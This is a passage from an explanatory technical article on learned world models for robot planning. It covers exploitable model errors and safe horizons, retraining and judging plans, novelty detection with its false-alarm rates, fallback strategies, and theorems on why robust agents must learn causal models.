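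The proof compares the direction of fastest policy improvement in the real environment with the direction in the model. If the directions differ, some small adjustment raises the policy's value in one and lowers it in the other, so the policies before and after the adjustment form a reversed pair. If the directions agree throughout some small region, the model and the environment must rank all policies the same way, because the values are ratios of polynomials in the action probabilities. A model that makes even a harmless mistake, such as treating two different policies as equally good, must therefore also reverse some other pair.

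Restricting the agent to good policies does not help, because the theorem also holds for the set of all policies within any fixed distance of the best one. It holds for policies that are almost deterministic too. For a finite list of policies, the team found no general condition that guarantees safety.

### A safe planning horizon

Many reversals are too small to matter, so the team also defines a tolerance, $\varepsilon$. A model is $\varepsilon$-exploitable if one policy scores more than $\varepsilon$ higher than another in the real environment but more than $\varepsilon$ lower in the model. It is possible to guarantee that a model is not $\varepsilon$-exploitable if the agent does not plan too far ahead.

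The guarantee depends on the model's worst error, $\delta$. For each state and action, take the largest difference between the probabilities that the model and the real environment give to any set of next states. The largest of these differences over all states and actions is $\delta$. The agent's horizon is $1/(1-\gamma)$, where $\gamma$ is the factor by which each further step reduces the weight of a reward. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, no pair of policies is $\varepsilon$-exploitable as long as the horizon is at most

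$$H(\varepsilon, \delta) = \frac{(1+\varepsilon) + \sqrt{(1-\varepsilon)^2 + 4\varepsilon/\delta}}{2}$$

If a model is never wrong by more than one percentage point ($\delta = 0.01$) and the tolerance equals the largest reward for one step ($\varepsilon = 1$), the square root is $\sqrt{400} = 20$ and the safe horizon is $(2 + 20)/2 = 11$ steps. A model 100 times as accurate ($\delta = 0.0001$) has a safe horizon of 101 steps. So for long horizons, planning ten times as far requires about 100 times the accuracy.

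The proof uses a known bound on the difference between any policy's value in the model and its real value, given $\delta$ and the horizon. A reversal with both gaps above $\varepsilon$ would require the model's errors on the two policies to total more than $2\varepsilon$, which is impossible within the safe horizon. The formula is the best possible, because a constructed pair of environments breaks the guarantee at any longer horizon.

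The theorems establish that a reversed pair exists, but not that a planner will find it or that the difference will be large. DINO-WM's model of Push-T is surely imperfect, yet in Tian and colleagues' test its planner lost none of the 46 problems it had solved. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* gives two small examples of exploitable models with a horizon of 10 steps. The largest reversals in them were worth 0.66 and 4.35, but the formula only ruled out reversals above 8.79 and 8.52, respectively.

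The worst error is also nearly impossible to measure outside a simulator. If the model is completely wrong about a single action in a single state, $\delta$ is 1 and the safe horizon for $\varepsilon = 1$ shrinks to two steps, even if no sensible plan goes near that state. The theorems cover only environments with finitely many states and actions, and this measure of error would be awkward to extend to a model like LeWM. LeWM predicts a single point, and any difference between two single-point predictions counts as the maximum error, however close the points are. The formula is therefore more useful for explaining why errors do so much damage over long plans than for certifying a robot.

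### Retraining on the planner's mistakes

The most direct remedy is to carry out the planner's plans, including the bad ones, and train the model on what really happens. Agrawal and colleagues tried this with gradient-based planning on DINO-WM. They executed the planner's actions in a simulator, added the resulting trajectories to the training data, trained the model further and repeated the process. Success rose from 68% to 88% in PointMaze but stayed at 76% in Push-T and 80% in Wall.

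A second method worked much better and needed no simulator. For each recorded step, the team computed which small change to the latent state and action would most increase the model's prediction error. They then trained the model to predict the recorded outcome despite that change. Success rose to 92% in Push-T, 96% in Wall and 98% in PointMaze. The cross-entropy method reached 92%, 82% and 92%, and took about ten times as long to plan.

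The second method changes the shape of the predicted cost more than it extends the model's coverage of new situations. After this training, the predicted cost changed more smoothly as the actions changed, which left fewer false low points where gradient descent could get stuck. The training also makes the model slightly inaccurate, because it learns to predict the same outcome for slightly different actions. When the team made these differences too large, performance suffered.

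The PointMaze result and the work of Qu and colleagues on driving both suggest that Agrawal and colleagues' conclusion, that more data alone will not make gradient-based planning work, is too strong. Qu and colleagues use a form of MPPI as their planner, and its model learns from failures staged in simulation. Weak drivers and scripted disturbances cause crashes, and an expert driving program labels every state along the way with the action it would have taken. The model then continues to learn from the planner's own driving. Every type of collision became rarer when this training updated the model's predictions of reward and collision risk as well as its dynamics. Whether retraining on a planner's mistakes helps may therefore depend on the planner and on which predictions the engineers update.

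### Using the model as a judge

An engineer can also keep the world model unchanged and use it differently in planning. Liu, Fang and colleagues (2026) argue in *CriticJEPA* that a world model is better at choosing between sensible plans than at guiding a long search. They studied AntMaze, where a simulated four-legged robot must navigate a maze. The original planner adjusts its plans with up to 90 gradient steps. Over the first 10 steps, the average true error fell from 25.3 to 23.0. After 90 steps it was 23.4, while the gap between true and predicted error had nearly doubled, from 8.6 to 16.7.

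They then gave the same model eight plans at a time, each group from one of three sources, and executed all of them from the same state. Random choice would pick the best plan in a group 12.5% of the time.

| Source of the plans | Model picks the best plan (%) | Average gap between true and predicted error |
|---|---|---|
| Results of long gradient searches | 12.0 | 17.4 |
| Recorded actions from similar states | 27.0 | 1.9 |
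| A generator trained on recordings | 22.0 | 1.2 |

The model ranked ordinary plans usefully but did no better than chance at ranking the plans found by its own searches. An error that affects all plans equally does not change their ranking, but a gradient search moves towards plans that the error makes look better. Part of the difference may arise because the best plans from eight similar searches are about equally good, which would make them hard to rank by any method.

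Liu, Fang and colleagues built a planner from this idea. Its generator learns from recordings which actions connect a state to a later one. The generator proposes up to a few hundred plans, the frozen world model rolls out each one once, and the planner picks the plan with the best predicted outcome. In AntMaze, this raised success from 67.6% to 78.7% with about one eightieth of the computation. Adding five small gradient steps, with a penalty for moving far from the original proposal, raised it to 89.1%. A single proposal used without evaluation succeeded only 44.7% of the time, so the world model's evaluation was essential there. In Cube, a single proposal already succeeded every time, so the world model could not improve the result.

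These are large gains, and the method also did better on new pairs of starts and goals. But the generator proposes behaviour like that in the recordings, which is probably why the model judges its plans accurately. The generator would be unlikely to propose actions that nobody had recorded, even if a task in a changed environment needed them.

### Asking people what looks real

People can often see that a predicted event is impossible even if they could not carry out the task themselves. *RENEW* (Bhamidipaty, Kochenderfer and Ramamoorthy, 2026) uses this ability to repair a world model without new demonstrations. A person compares two short predicted trajectories and picks the more realistic one, and training raises the probability the model assigns to it. The person must judge realism rather than success. If a predicted agent reaches the exit of a maze quickly by passing through a wall,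 someone judging success might choose that trajectory and reinforce the error.

To reduce the number of labels needed, RENEW trains several copies of the model and collects comparisons mainly for states where their predictions disagree, a common sign of epistemic uncertainty. In 10-by-10 mazes, 1,600 comparisons raised the share of correct predictions from 87.6% to 97.2%, compared with 93.2% when the states were chosen at random. Training a model from scratch on comparisons took about a million of them to reach an accuracy similar to that from 1,000 ordinary recorded steps.

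The evidence is preliminary because Bhamidipaty and colleagues measured the accuracy and uncertainty of the predictions, not whether the plans succeeded. They also used a program that knew the true rules in place of human judges. People would easily notice an agent passing through a wall but could well miss an error like the one in Wall, where the model moved the agent half as far as it should have.

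## Can a system tell that a situation is new, and what should it do then?

Nobody can check every prediction while a robot is working, so engineers look for an automatic sign that the robot has entered unfamiliar conditions. Predictors like LeWM's return a single point with no measure of uncertainty, so the sign has to come from elsewhere. Engineers usually compute a novelty score at each step and raise an alarm when it passes a threshold. The agent then needs a way to respond, and a poor response can do more harm than ignoring the alarm.

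### Four signals and how to compute them

Surprise is the gap between what a model predicted and what the agent then observed. For a model that predicts a single point, it is the distance between the predicted latent state and the one that the encoder computes from the new image:

$$e_t = \lVert z_t - \hat{z}_t \rVert$$

Dreamer models predict a probability distribution over latent states, so they compare two distributions. The first uses only the agent's history $h_t$, and the second also uses the new image $x_t$. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far apart they are, and is zero when they are identical:

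$$\text{surprise} = \mathrm{KL}\big[\,p(z_t \mid h_t, x_t)\,\Vert\,p(z_t \mid h_t)\,\big]$$

Reconstruction error is a score equal to the squared difference between a latent state and an autoencoder's reconstruction of it. An autoencoder is a network that compresses its input into a short code and then rebuilds the input from that code. If it is trained on familiar latent states, it rebuilds them well and tends to rebuild unfamiliar ones badly.

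A third signal is distance to the training data. The Mahalanobis distance measures how far a latent state is from the average $\mu$ of the training states, and gives more weight to directions in which those states varied little. Here $\Sigma$ is their covariance matrix:

$$D^2 = (z - \mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (z - \mu)$$

For disagreement, engineers train several predictors that differ in their random starting weights and in the samples of data they receive. The predictors should agree where data were plentiful and may diverge where data were scarce. With $K$ predictors and an average prediction $\bar{z}$, a common measure is

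$$d = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \lVert \hat{z}^{(k)} - \bar{z} \rVert^2$$

An agent can measure surprise only after it acts, because surprise requires a real observation. The other three signals can score an imagined state in advance, which makes them attractive for planning, but they don't check predictions against real observations.

Distance also depends on which features the encoder has learned. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, trained an image classifier on aeroplanes, cats and trucks and tested it on pictures of dogs. The Mahalanobis distance separated the dogs from the familiar classes with an AUROC of only 0.537, where 0.5 is chance. The classifier's training had not required features that distinguish dogs from cats. In larger classifiers, using only the most relevant features raised the AUROC by more than 10 percentage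 points on average, but the best features for one kind of new image worked less well for others.

### A surprise detector without a threshold

Choosing a threshold requires some idea of what novelties to expect. Zollicoffer, Eaton and colleagues (2023), in *Novelty Detection in Reinforcement Learning with World Models*, avoid this by comparing surprise with another quantity from the same model. Their detector treats a step as normal if

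$$\mathrm{KL}[p(z_t|h_t,x_t)\Vert p(z_t|h_t)] \le \mathrm{KL}[p(z_t|h_t,x_t)\Vert p(z_t|h_0)] - \mathrm{KL}[p(z_t|h_t,x_t)\Vert p(z_t|h_0,x_t)]$$

where $h_0$ is an empty history. The left side is surprise. The right side is how much the current image would help a model with no memory, measured by how much closer it brings that model to the full estimate. In familiar surroundings the image helps a lot and surprise is small. A strange image tends to increase surprise and to be less helpful, so the inequality fails and the detector raises an alarm.

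The team trained DreamerV2 agents in grid worlds, Atari games and robot simulations. They then altered each environment without retraining the agents and recorded 300 episodes per alteration. In Freeway, a game about crossing a busy road, the detector flagged the change almost at once when the cars became invisible. In unaltered Atari games and robot simulations, the detector's false-positive rate was at most 1%. RIQN, an earlier detector that uses an ensemble of models, averaged 31% on Atari and 28% on the robots, even though the team had tuned its settings. RIQN detected some changes to the robots sooner, perhaps because it raised alarms so readily.

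The surprise score gave mixed results when the physics changed. For a walking robot with altered friction, its AUROC was at least 0.96. For a running four-legged robot with altered damping (how quickly its motion dies away), the AUROC was about 0.51 and the average delay was 90 to 113 steps. Neither of the other two detectors exceeded 0.49 in that test, so the images may have contained too little evidence of the change.

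An alarm can also correctly detect that a situation is unfamiliar to the model but still be useless to the operator. In one grid world, the agent had always walked from left to right through a door, so it had never needed to look back through the doorway. The experimenters disabled the goal and wanted the detector to flag that change, but it often flagged unfamiliar views around the door instead. Its accuracy was 49%, rising to 91% when they trained the agent from both sides of the door.

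### When novelty is rare, most alarms are false

Suppose that one step in 10,000 is novel, and that a detector catches 99% of novel steps and wrongly flags 1% of ordinary ones. In a million steps, 100 are novel and the detector catches 99 of them. The other 999,900 steps produce 9,999 false alarms. The chance that any particular alarm is right is therefore

$$P(\text{novel} \mid \text{alarm}) = \frac{0.99 \times 0.0001}{0.99 \times 0.0001 + 0.01 \times 0.9999} \approx 0.0098$$

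or about 1%. A robot that takes 15 steps a second would have a false alarm roughly every seven seconds. For half of the alarms to be right, the false-positive rate would have to fall to about one in 10,000. A high AUROC does not rule out this problem, because it compares one novel case with one ordinary case and ignores how common each is.

If a novelty lasts, the agent can wait for a second alarm before responding. Two false alarms in a row would occur about once in 10,000 steps if they were independent, and the detector would still flag both of the first two steps of a lasting change about 98% of the time. But neighbouring camera frames look alike, so a reflection that causes one false alarm will probably cause several. Waiting also uses up time the agent may need to avoid an accident.

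Alarms that are right 1% of the time can be useful, depending on what they trigger. In this example there are 101 false alarms for each correct one, so a response is worthwhile only if the harm it prevents is more than 101 times the harm done by each needless response. Slowing down slightly might meet that standard, but calling a human operator every seven seconds would not, because the operator would soon stop paying attention.

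### Familiar scenes with changed physics

Khan and Šiljak (2026), in *Nothing to Disagree About*, tested whether disagreement between predictors can reveal a change in physics in Push-T. They trained three predictors on DINO-WM's frozen image features, and another network to convert latent states into positions on the table so they could measure errors in physical terms. They then ran 200 pairs of episodes that were identical until the physics changed in one of them. At each step the predictors received the last three real frames. The figures below are ratios of the changed episode to the unchanged one.

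| Change | Physical error | Surprise | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slippery floor | 2.79 | 2.08 | 0.77 |
| More friction between agent and block | 1.45 | 1.30 | 1.07 |
| Sudden shove to the block | 11.2 | 5.08 | 1.00 |

Disagreement decreased on the slippery floor, even though the predictions there were much worse. A disagreement threshold that flagged 5% of ordinary episodes flagged only 2% of the slippery ones. Disagreement rose most, by a factor of 1.13, when the team changed the lighting but not the physics.

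The cause seems to be that the predictors ignore how the block has been moving. Khan and Šiljak replaced the earlier frames in the history with copies of the current one, which removed all evidence of motion. On the slippery floor, this changed the prediction error by less than 3%, both for their own predictors and for the released DINO-WM model. A small classifier could use the same image features to distinguish slippery from normal episodes, with an AUROC of 0.77, so the features did contain usable evidence. But the training recordings had a single level of friction, and the block moved only when the agent pushed it, so a predictor could do well from the current image and action alone. All three predictors learned to rely on these and made similar mistakes. Khan and Šiljak argue that a more varied ensemble would not help, though they did not test one.

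Their predictors were trained for only about 5% as many steps as the released model, and the experiment covers one task. But Cao and Bansal (2026) found the same pattern with a Dreamer model in *When World Models Lie*. In their test, a simulated car drove into a slippery zone that increased its speed by half. Surprise rose sharply as the car entered the zone, but disagreement stayed below the alarm threshold until the car hit an obstacle.

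Disagreement is still useful for judging difficulty in familiar conditions, but much less useful as evidence that the world has changed. In Khan and Šiljak's unaltered episodes, its rank correlation with the physical error was 0.56 one step ahead and fell to 0.22 by the fifteenth step of a rollout.

Surprise fails in a different way, because it only detects changes that affect what the agent observes. Suppose someone refills a familiar water bottle with a clear cleaning fluid. The bottle would look and move as before, and the liquid would pour like water. A household robot's model would therefore predict the scene accurately, and the robot could serve the fluid without any surprise, even though it is unsafe to drink.

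### Limits on learning to detect the unknown

Some of these failures would remain even with unlimited training data. In *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* (2022), Fang, Li and colleagues studied a learner that trains only on familiar examples and must then classify familiar inputs and flag all others. They call detection learnable if, as the training data grow, the learner approaches the best detector available to it for every combination of familiar and novel data under consideration. They prove that, except in trivial cases, detection is not learnable if the novel data can be anything.

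The difficulty is overlap, meaning inputs that can occur in both familiar and novel situations. Let $R_{\text{in}}(h)$ be the error of a detector $h$ on familiar data, $R_{\text{out}}(h)$ its error on novel data, and $\alpha$ the weight given to novel data. Detection is learnable only if, for every $\alpha$ from 0 up to 1,

$$\inf_h \big[(1-\alpha)R_{\text{in}}(h) + \alpha R_{\text{out}}(h)\big] = (1-\alpha)\inf_h R_{\text{in}}(h) + \alpha \inf_h R_{\text{out}}(h)$$

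where "inf" means the lowest error any available detector can approach. In effect, one detector has to be the best at both jobs. Consider an ordinary-looking image of a Push-T table that may or may not be sticky. A detector that accepts the image misses every sticky table, and one that flags it raises a false alarm at every normal table. The better choice depends on how common sticky tables are, and the training data contain no information about that.

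Fang and colleagues show that, even without the overlap, detection with standard fully connected networks is learnable only if the number of possible inputs is finite. They also show that detection is learnable in some cases, for example when novel images differ clearly from familiar ones in both content and style. They conclude that engineers need different detectors for different settings and should not expect a universal one. *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024) extends the impossibility results to another measure of success, AUROC.

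Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) show in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* that several of the negative results become positive under a weaker standard, which allows the amount of data needed to vary from case to case. Detection is therefore more feasible than the original theorems suggest, but an engineer who doesn't know which case applies still can't tell how much data is enough.

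The theorems also concern single inputs, whereas an agent can act and watch what happens. If the test is safe, the agent can push an object and discover that the table is sticky, which no detector could identify from the first image.

### Ignoring bad input

If a sensor fails but the world has not changed, an agent can ignore the sensor. *World Model Robustness via Surprise Recognition* (Zollicoffer, Chopra and colleagues, 2026) tests this in two simulators, CARLA for urban driving and Safety Gymnasium for robots that must avoid hazards. An agent with several sensors finds the combination of inputs that causes the least surprise and acts on it. The team had to switch off sensors at random during training, because otherwise a missing sensor would itself be surprising.

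The experiments used sensors corrupted by noise, glare, jitter, delays and other faults, with 15,000 steps collected for each setting. In CARLA, up to five sensors failed at once. The method generally kept the agent's score higher than the alternatives did, including an agent trained on noisy images. At least one sensor always worked, so the experiments didn't test what happens when all of them fail.

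When an agent with a single sensor rejects an image, it has no other input, so it uses its own predictions instead. It rejects an image whose reconstruction error is more than five standard deviations above normal, unless a cleaned-up version passes the same test. While it is rejecting images, its predicted state gradually drifts away from the real one, and it corrects its internal state when it next accepts an image. In CARLA's four-lane driving task, this method scored highest under every type of corruption shown. Applying the same idea to NVIDIA's Cosmos, a video world model, with 75% of the input corrupted raised the average quality score of the generated video from 0.755 to 0.810, although better video does not necessarily mean better decisions.

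Choosing the least surprising input is risky when the surprise comes from a real change on the road, and suits a fault such as a dirty lens much better. If a pedestrian steps out where only one camera can see them, that camera's input may be both the most surprising and the most important. A row of cones across a freeway, as in the Waymo closures, could have the same effect.

### Staying close to known behaviour

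An agent can also avoid unfamiliar states by making them costly in its plans. Jing and Boularias (2025), in *Bounding Distributional Shifts in World Modeling through Novelty Detection*, added an autoencoder to DINO-WM and trained it on the same images as the world model. During planning, the autoencoder tries to rebuild every predicted state, and its error adds to the cost of the plan:

$$L = L_{\text{goal}} + w \sum_i L_{\text{rec}}(\hat{z}_i)$$

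The weight $w$ sets how strongly the planner avoids unfamiliar states. The team deliberately used small training sets of random actions, so the world models had large gaps. A simulated robot arm had to arrange loose particles, a rope or a cloth to match a goal image. The score was the Chamfer distance, which measures how far one cloud of points is from another.

| Task | DINO-WM | With the autoencoder |
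|---|---|---|
| Particles | 0.391 | 0.362 |
| Rope | 1.394 | 1.014 |
| Cloth | 9.228 | 5.372 |

The distance fell by 7%, 27% and 42%, but each result is an average over only five scenes and uses the best of the four weights tried for that task. With a weight of 0.125, the particle result was worse than without the autoencoder (0.422). On the cloth task, the distance rose and fell irregularly as the weight increased, which suggests chance had a large effect.

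By contrast, Tian and colleagues found that similar scores barely detected failed plans, probably because those plans failed for different reasons. A planner using a model trained on little data can easily stray into strange-looking states, which the autoencoder penalises. It would not penalise a normal-looking state that the planned actions could never produce. It also scores only imagined states, so it would not detect that the real floor had become slippery. Another drawback, which Jing and Boularias acknowledge, is that the planner avoids unseen states even when one of them would be the best way to the goal.

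### Stopping, handing over and adjusting caution

The main advantage of stopping is that the system doesn't need to know what has changed. But Cao and Bansal show that a robot that treats everything unfamiliar as unsafe can fail to finish its task. In their simulation, a robot arm had to place a globe on a shelf without knocking over a vase. One existing safety filter, UNISafe, treats states with high disagreement as unsafe and hands control to a backup policy. When the team introduced mismatches in timing, UNISafe had the fewest accidents of all the methods, but the arm often stalled and never finished. Disagreement was high enough to stop the arm unnecessarily, although it had been too low to save the car in the slippery zone.

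Cao and Bansal's own filter becomes more cautious as surprise increases. It starts with a learned safety value $V(z)$, where low values mean danger. Instead of checking only the predicted next state, it checks the worst state within a radius $q$ of it:

$$\bar{V}(\hat{z}_{t+1}) = \min_{\lVert z - \hat{z}_{t+1} \rVert \le q} V(z)$$

The radius grows, up to a fixed limit, when recent prediction errors exceed it on more than a chosen share of steps (20% in these experiments). The backup policy takes over when the worst-case value drops below a threshold, and it returns control once the value recovers. In simulation with timing mismatches, this filter completed the most tasks. In a test with delayed camera images, where a real robot arm used a dustpan to throw a tomato into a bin, the filter rescued twice as many throws that would otherwise have missed as the best competing method did.

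This is a better compromise than stopping at every unfamiliar state, but the filter reacts only after an error has appeared. Its statistical guarantee limits how often errors exceed the radius but does not ensure that the robot avoids accidents. The backup policy also learned inside the same fallible world model.

Handing control to a person brings in knowledge the model lacks, but the person needs time to understand the scene. A car travelling at 100 kilometres an hour covers about 140 metres in five seconds. Wang and colleagues recommend that evaluations count failed handovers and unnecessary interventions as well as missed alarms. They also recommend reporting whether the fallback was available when needed and how much useful work the system's caution prevented, which a detector's accuracy alone does not measure.

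### Gathering information and updating

If the change is lasting, the agent should learn, since an agent that keeps stopping will never do its job in the new conditions. In *World Action Verifier*, Liu, Feng and colleagues (2026) developed a way to choose which experience to collect. A network trained on videos proposes plausible future states, and a second network infers which action would lead to each one. The world model then predicts the result of each action. The agent tries the action for which the prediction differs most from the proposed state, and trains on what happens.

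Across nine simulated tasks, world models trained this way needed about half as much data as those trained with other methods, and the policies that used them performed about 22% better. Given 200 recorded trajectories from a changed setting, the models also adapted better to new backgrounds, objects and interactions. Liu, Feng and colleagues do not choose actions by the model's own uncertainty or disagreement, because these measures have the same blind spots as the model. However, their method seeks out the actions whose results the model predicts worst, which is efficient in a simulator but could be dangerous in a real setting such as a kitchen.

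A more careful agent would weigh the value of information against the risk of obtaining it. Ceriscioli and Mohan (2026), in *Planning under Distribution Shifts with Causal POMDPs*, provide a theory for this. A POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, is a planning problem in which the agent cannot see the full state and keeps a probability for each possibility, called its belief. Ceriscioli and Mohan extend the belief to cover the kind of environment as well. Each kind is the original environment with some of its mechanisms altered by an intervention $\sigma$, such as a change in friction. After action $a$ and observation $o'$, the agent updates its joint belief by

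$$b'(s', \sigma) \propto O(s', o') \sum_s b(s, \sigma)\, T(s' \mid s, a; \sigma)$$

Here $T$ is the probability of moving from state $s$ to $s'$ in that kind of environment, and $O$ is 1 if the observation is compatible with $s'$ and 0 otherwise. Environments become more probable if they made the observation likely.

Suppose a Push-T agent initially assigns 99% probability to a normal floor and 1% to a slippery one. It pushes the block, which slides a long way. If a push causes a slide that long 5% of the time on a normal floor and 80% of the time on a slippery one, the probability of a slippery floor rises to 14%. A second long slide raises it to 72% and a third to 98%. At 14%, the agent can prefer gentle pushes, which work on either floor and provide more evidence, instead of ignoring the alarm or stopping.

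Ceriscioli and Mohan prove that the best achievable value over a fixed number of steps is a piecewise linear and convex function of this joint belief. For any fixed plan, the expected value is a weighted average over the possibilities, so it changes linearly with the belief. The best value at each belief is the highest of these lines. Existing planning algorithms rely on this shape, so they still apply when the environment is unknown. Convexity also means that free information never reduces the expected value, and a planner can work out whether a test push is worth making.

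The paper has no experiments, and the approach has two serious limits. First, the agent considers only the kinds of environment in its prior. If the prior gives a magnet under the table zero probability, no evidence will raise that probability. Second, the agent may be unable to tell from its observations what changed. Suppose someone alters a fair coin so that it comes up heads 75% of the time. They may have turned half of the tails into heads, or turned all the tails into heads and half of the heads into tails. Both changes produce the same results from a fair coin, but if the coin had always come up heads, the first would have no effect and the second would make it fair.

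### Why no fallback is safe everywhere

A fallback is also an action, and its consequences depend on the situation. Freezing in an intersection, as happened during the San Francisco power failure, is dangerous. Pulling over may be safer, but it requires a clear view of the roadside, which a car with failed cameras lacks. Returning to familiar behaviour helps if the agent has strayed from a safe routine, but does harm if the routine has become dangerous.

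Knowing that a situation is new does not show a system which response is safe, however good its novelty detector is. Imagine that a car's sensors produce the same unfamiliar pattern for a drifting plastic sheet and for a person lying on the road. If a lorry is close behind, braking hard for the sheet could cause a crash, but driving on could kill the person. A system that relies only on the sensor readings must respond the same way in both cases.

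Engineers can make a fallback, such as stopping, safe within known limits. If they keep people out of a robot arm's reach and restrict the arm to light objects, stopping can be safe whatever its cameras show. A delivery robot gets similar protection from always moving slowly enough to stop within the distance it can see. These protections depend on physical facts that someone can check without relying on the world model.

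## Must a system that copes with change have a causal model?

A fallback lets an agent get by without knowing what has changed, but an agent needs more than that to keep doing its job well after a change. Several theorems concern what it has to know. The oldest, Roger Conant and Ross Ashby's good regulator theorem (1970), allows the "model" of a system to be as trivial as a controller that takes the same action in every state, although people often quote it as showing that anything that controls a system well must be a model of that system. *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) proves the stronger result that, in its setting, an agent that performs well under a large enough range of changes must have learned how causes and effects are connected in its environment.

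### Regret, causes and interventions

Regret measures how far an agent falls short of the best possible policy. Let $U$ be the agent's utility, a score for how well things turn out, let $\pi$ be its policy, and let $\pi^*$ be the best policy under the same conditions. The regret is

$$\delta = \mathbb{E}^{\pi^*}[U] - \mathbb{E}^{\pi}[U]$$

If the best policy reaches a goal in 90% of trials and the agent reaches it in 85%, the agent's regret is 0.05. An agent that fails half the time in thick fog has zero regret if no policy could do better with the same information.

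A causal model consists of a graph $G$, with arrows from causes to effects, and a set of probabilities $P(v_i \mid \mathrm{pa}_i)$, which give the chance that variable $i$ takes the value $v_i$ when its direct causes have the values $\mathrm{pa}_i$. In Push-T, arrows would run from the agent's push and the table's friction to the block's movement, but no arrow would run there from the block's colour. Such a model predicts the results of interventions as well as correlations.

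Richens and Everitt use local interventions, which change a variable by a rule that doesn't depend on any other variable. Setting the friction to one level is a local intervention, and so is moving an object 10 centimetres to the left of where it would have been. A mixture of interventions applies one chosen at random with fixed probabilities. Let $\Sigma$ be the set of all such mixtures, and let $\pi_\sigma$ be the policy the agent follows under the mixture $\sigma$.

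### The three theorems

The first theorem concerns a perfect agent. If its policy is optimal under every mixture in $\Sigma$, then those policies together determine the causal model:

$$\{\pi^*_\sigma\}_{\sigma \in \Sigma} \;\Longrightarrow\; (G, P)$$

The model covers every variable that affects the utility, directly or indirectly, including variables the agent never observes. The theorem holds for almost all environments. Exceptions occur only when the numbers are finely balanced, such as when a variable changes the spread of a payoff but never its average.

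The second theorem allows for mistakes. If the agent's regret is at most $\delta$ under every mixture, its policies determine an approximate model with probabilities $P'$. For small regret,

$$|P'(v_i \mid \mathrm{pa}_i) - P(v_i \mid \mathrm{pa}_i)| \lesssim k\,\delta$$

where $k$ is a constant that depends on the environment. Halving the regret therefore halves the bound on the error. The approximate graph may lack some arrows, because mistakes can hide a weak causal link.

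The third theorem is the converse. Anyone with the true causal model can work out an optimal policy for any utility that depends on the model's variables, under any intervention on them. If the model's probabilities are wrong by at most a small amount $\varepsilon$, the regret grows in proportion to $\varepsilon$. An accurate causal model is therefore necessary and sufficient for low regret under these changes.

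The LessWrong post *summary of robust agents learn causal world model* explains the intuition behind the first two theorems. To keep utility high despite disturbances, an agent has to know how utility depends on its direct causes, how those depend on their own causes, and so on.

The agent has "learned" a causal model only in the sense that someone could calculate the model from a complete list of the agent's policies under all the mixtures. The agent need not store a graph anywhere, and the theorems apply to any design and any training method.

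### How a change of decision reveals a probability

The proof works by finding the point at which an agent's prediction changes. Suppose an agent predicts whether a road will be icy or clear, and earns one point if it is right. An ungritted road is icy with probability 0.7, and a gritted one with probability 0.1. (*Causal Discovery via Adaptive Agents in Multi-Agent and Sequential Decision Tasks* (Ceriscioli and Mohan, 2025) uses these probabilities in an example with abstract variables.) A tester knows neither probability and can see only the agent's predictions.

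The tester announces a mixture of two interventions. With probability $q$, nobody grits the road. Otherwise, a heater keeps it clear. The agent knows $q$ but not which intervention took place, so the chance of ice is $0.7q$. An optimal agent predicts ice when this is above one half, which means when $q$ is above 5/7. The tester tries many values of $q$, finds that the agent switches at 5/7, and calculates

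$$P(\text{icy} \mid \text{ungritted}) = \frac{0.5}{5/7} = 0.7$$

For the gritted road, the agent's normal prediction is "clear", so the tester mixes gritting with an intervention that guarantees ice. The agent switches at $q = 5/9$, which shows that a gritted road is clear with probability 0.9. Forcing the road to be gritted lowered the chance of ice from 0.7 to 0.1, so the graph needs an arrow from gritting to ice. It cannot also have an arrow from ice to gritting, because the theorem assumes no causal loops. In a larger environment, the tester works backwards from the utility in this way, varying one variable at a time and holding the others fixed.

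An agent with some regret may switch slightly too early or too late. If its regret can be as high as 0.05, it may switch anywhere between $q = 0.679$ and $q = 0.75$, and the tester's estimate of 0.7 could be anywhere from 0.667 to 0.737. If its regret is at most 0.01, the estimate would be between 0.693 and 0.707. If gritting lowered the chance of ice only from 0.70 to 0.68, the decisions of an agent with regret as high as 0.05 might not reveal any effect.

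Richens and Everitt tested the method on 1,000 randomly generated environments, each with two hidden binary variables. They recovered the graph and the probabilities from simulated agents with different levels of regret, and compared the errors with those from random guessing. These environments are about as small as the road example.

### What the assumptions leave out

In the road example, the tester tells the agent which mixture of interventions applies. *summary of robust agents learn causal world model* objects that this is unnatural, since a real agent must detect changes through its own senses. Richens and Everitt reply that coping with unannounced changes is harder than coping with announced ones, so it requires at least the same knowledge. This reply works for the first two theorems but not for the third. A doctor who moves to a ward where every patient has had a certain treatment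 can use causal knowledge to adjust the diagnoses, provided someone mentions the treatment. A Push-T agent with a perfect model of friction can still push too hard if it has not noticed that the table is slippery.

The set of interventions is also enormous, since it includes every local change to every variable, including hidden ones, and every mixture of those changes. Nobody has shown that a real agent has low regret across such a set. Richens and Everitt expect that an agent robust to fewer changes would still have to learn part of the causal model. That seems likely, but the part could be small. For example, an agent that copes with blocks of every colour might have learned nothing about friction.

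Some changes fall outside the set. Adding a new variable, such as a magnet under the Push-T table, is not an intervention on the existing variables. Neither is changing the agent's goal or changing how cases are selected, as when a hospital starts to admit only the sickest patients. The theorems also require that no single decision is best in all conditions. If stopping were always the best decision, an agent could be perfectly robust without knowing anything about its surroundings.

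For planning agents, the most restrictive assumption in Richens and Everitt's proof is that decisions do not affect the environment. This holds for tasks such as predicting ice on a road or labelling an image, but in Push-T the agent pushes a block in order to move it. The proof therefore does not cover Push-T or most of robotics, although Richens and Everitt expected that others could extend it.

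### Decisions that change the environment

Ceriscioli and Mohan proved this extension in their conference paper *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation* (2025). They showed that robust agents must have learned a causal model even when their actions affect what they are trying to control. "Mediation" means that an action influences the utility through another part of the environment.

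Their earlier workshop paper illustrates the idea with an AI system that controls a sprinkler. The system observes the month, which affects the chance of rain. Its reward is higher if the grass is wet and lower if it uses the sprinkler. The sprinkler affects the reward partly by wetting the grass, so the original theorems do not apply. Ceriscioli and Mohan's algorithm still works backwards from the utility and finds the switching points, but it accounts for the system's influence.

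In the workshop version, the tester must already know several things, including which variables the decision directly affects and with what probabilities. In the sprinkler example, the tester would have to know how watering wets the grass, and would recover only the rest of the model, such as how rain depends on the month. This is a significant gap, because a planner most needs to predict the direct effects of its actions.

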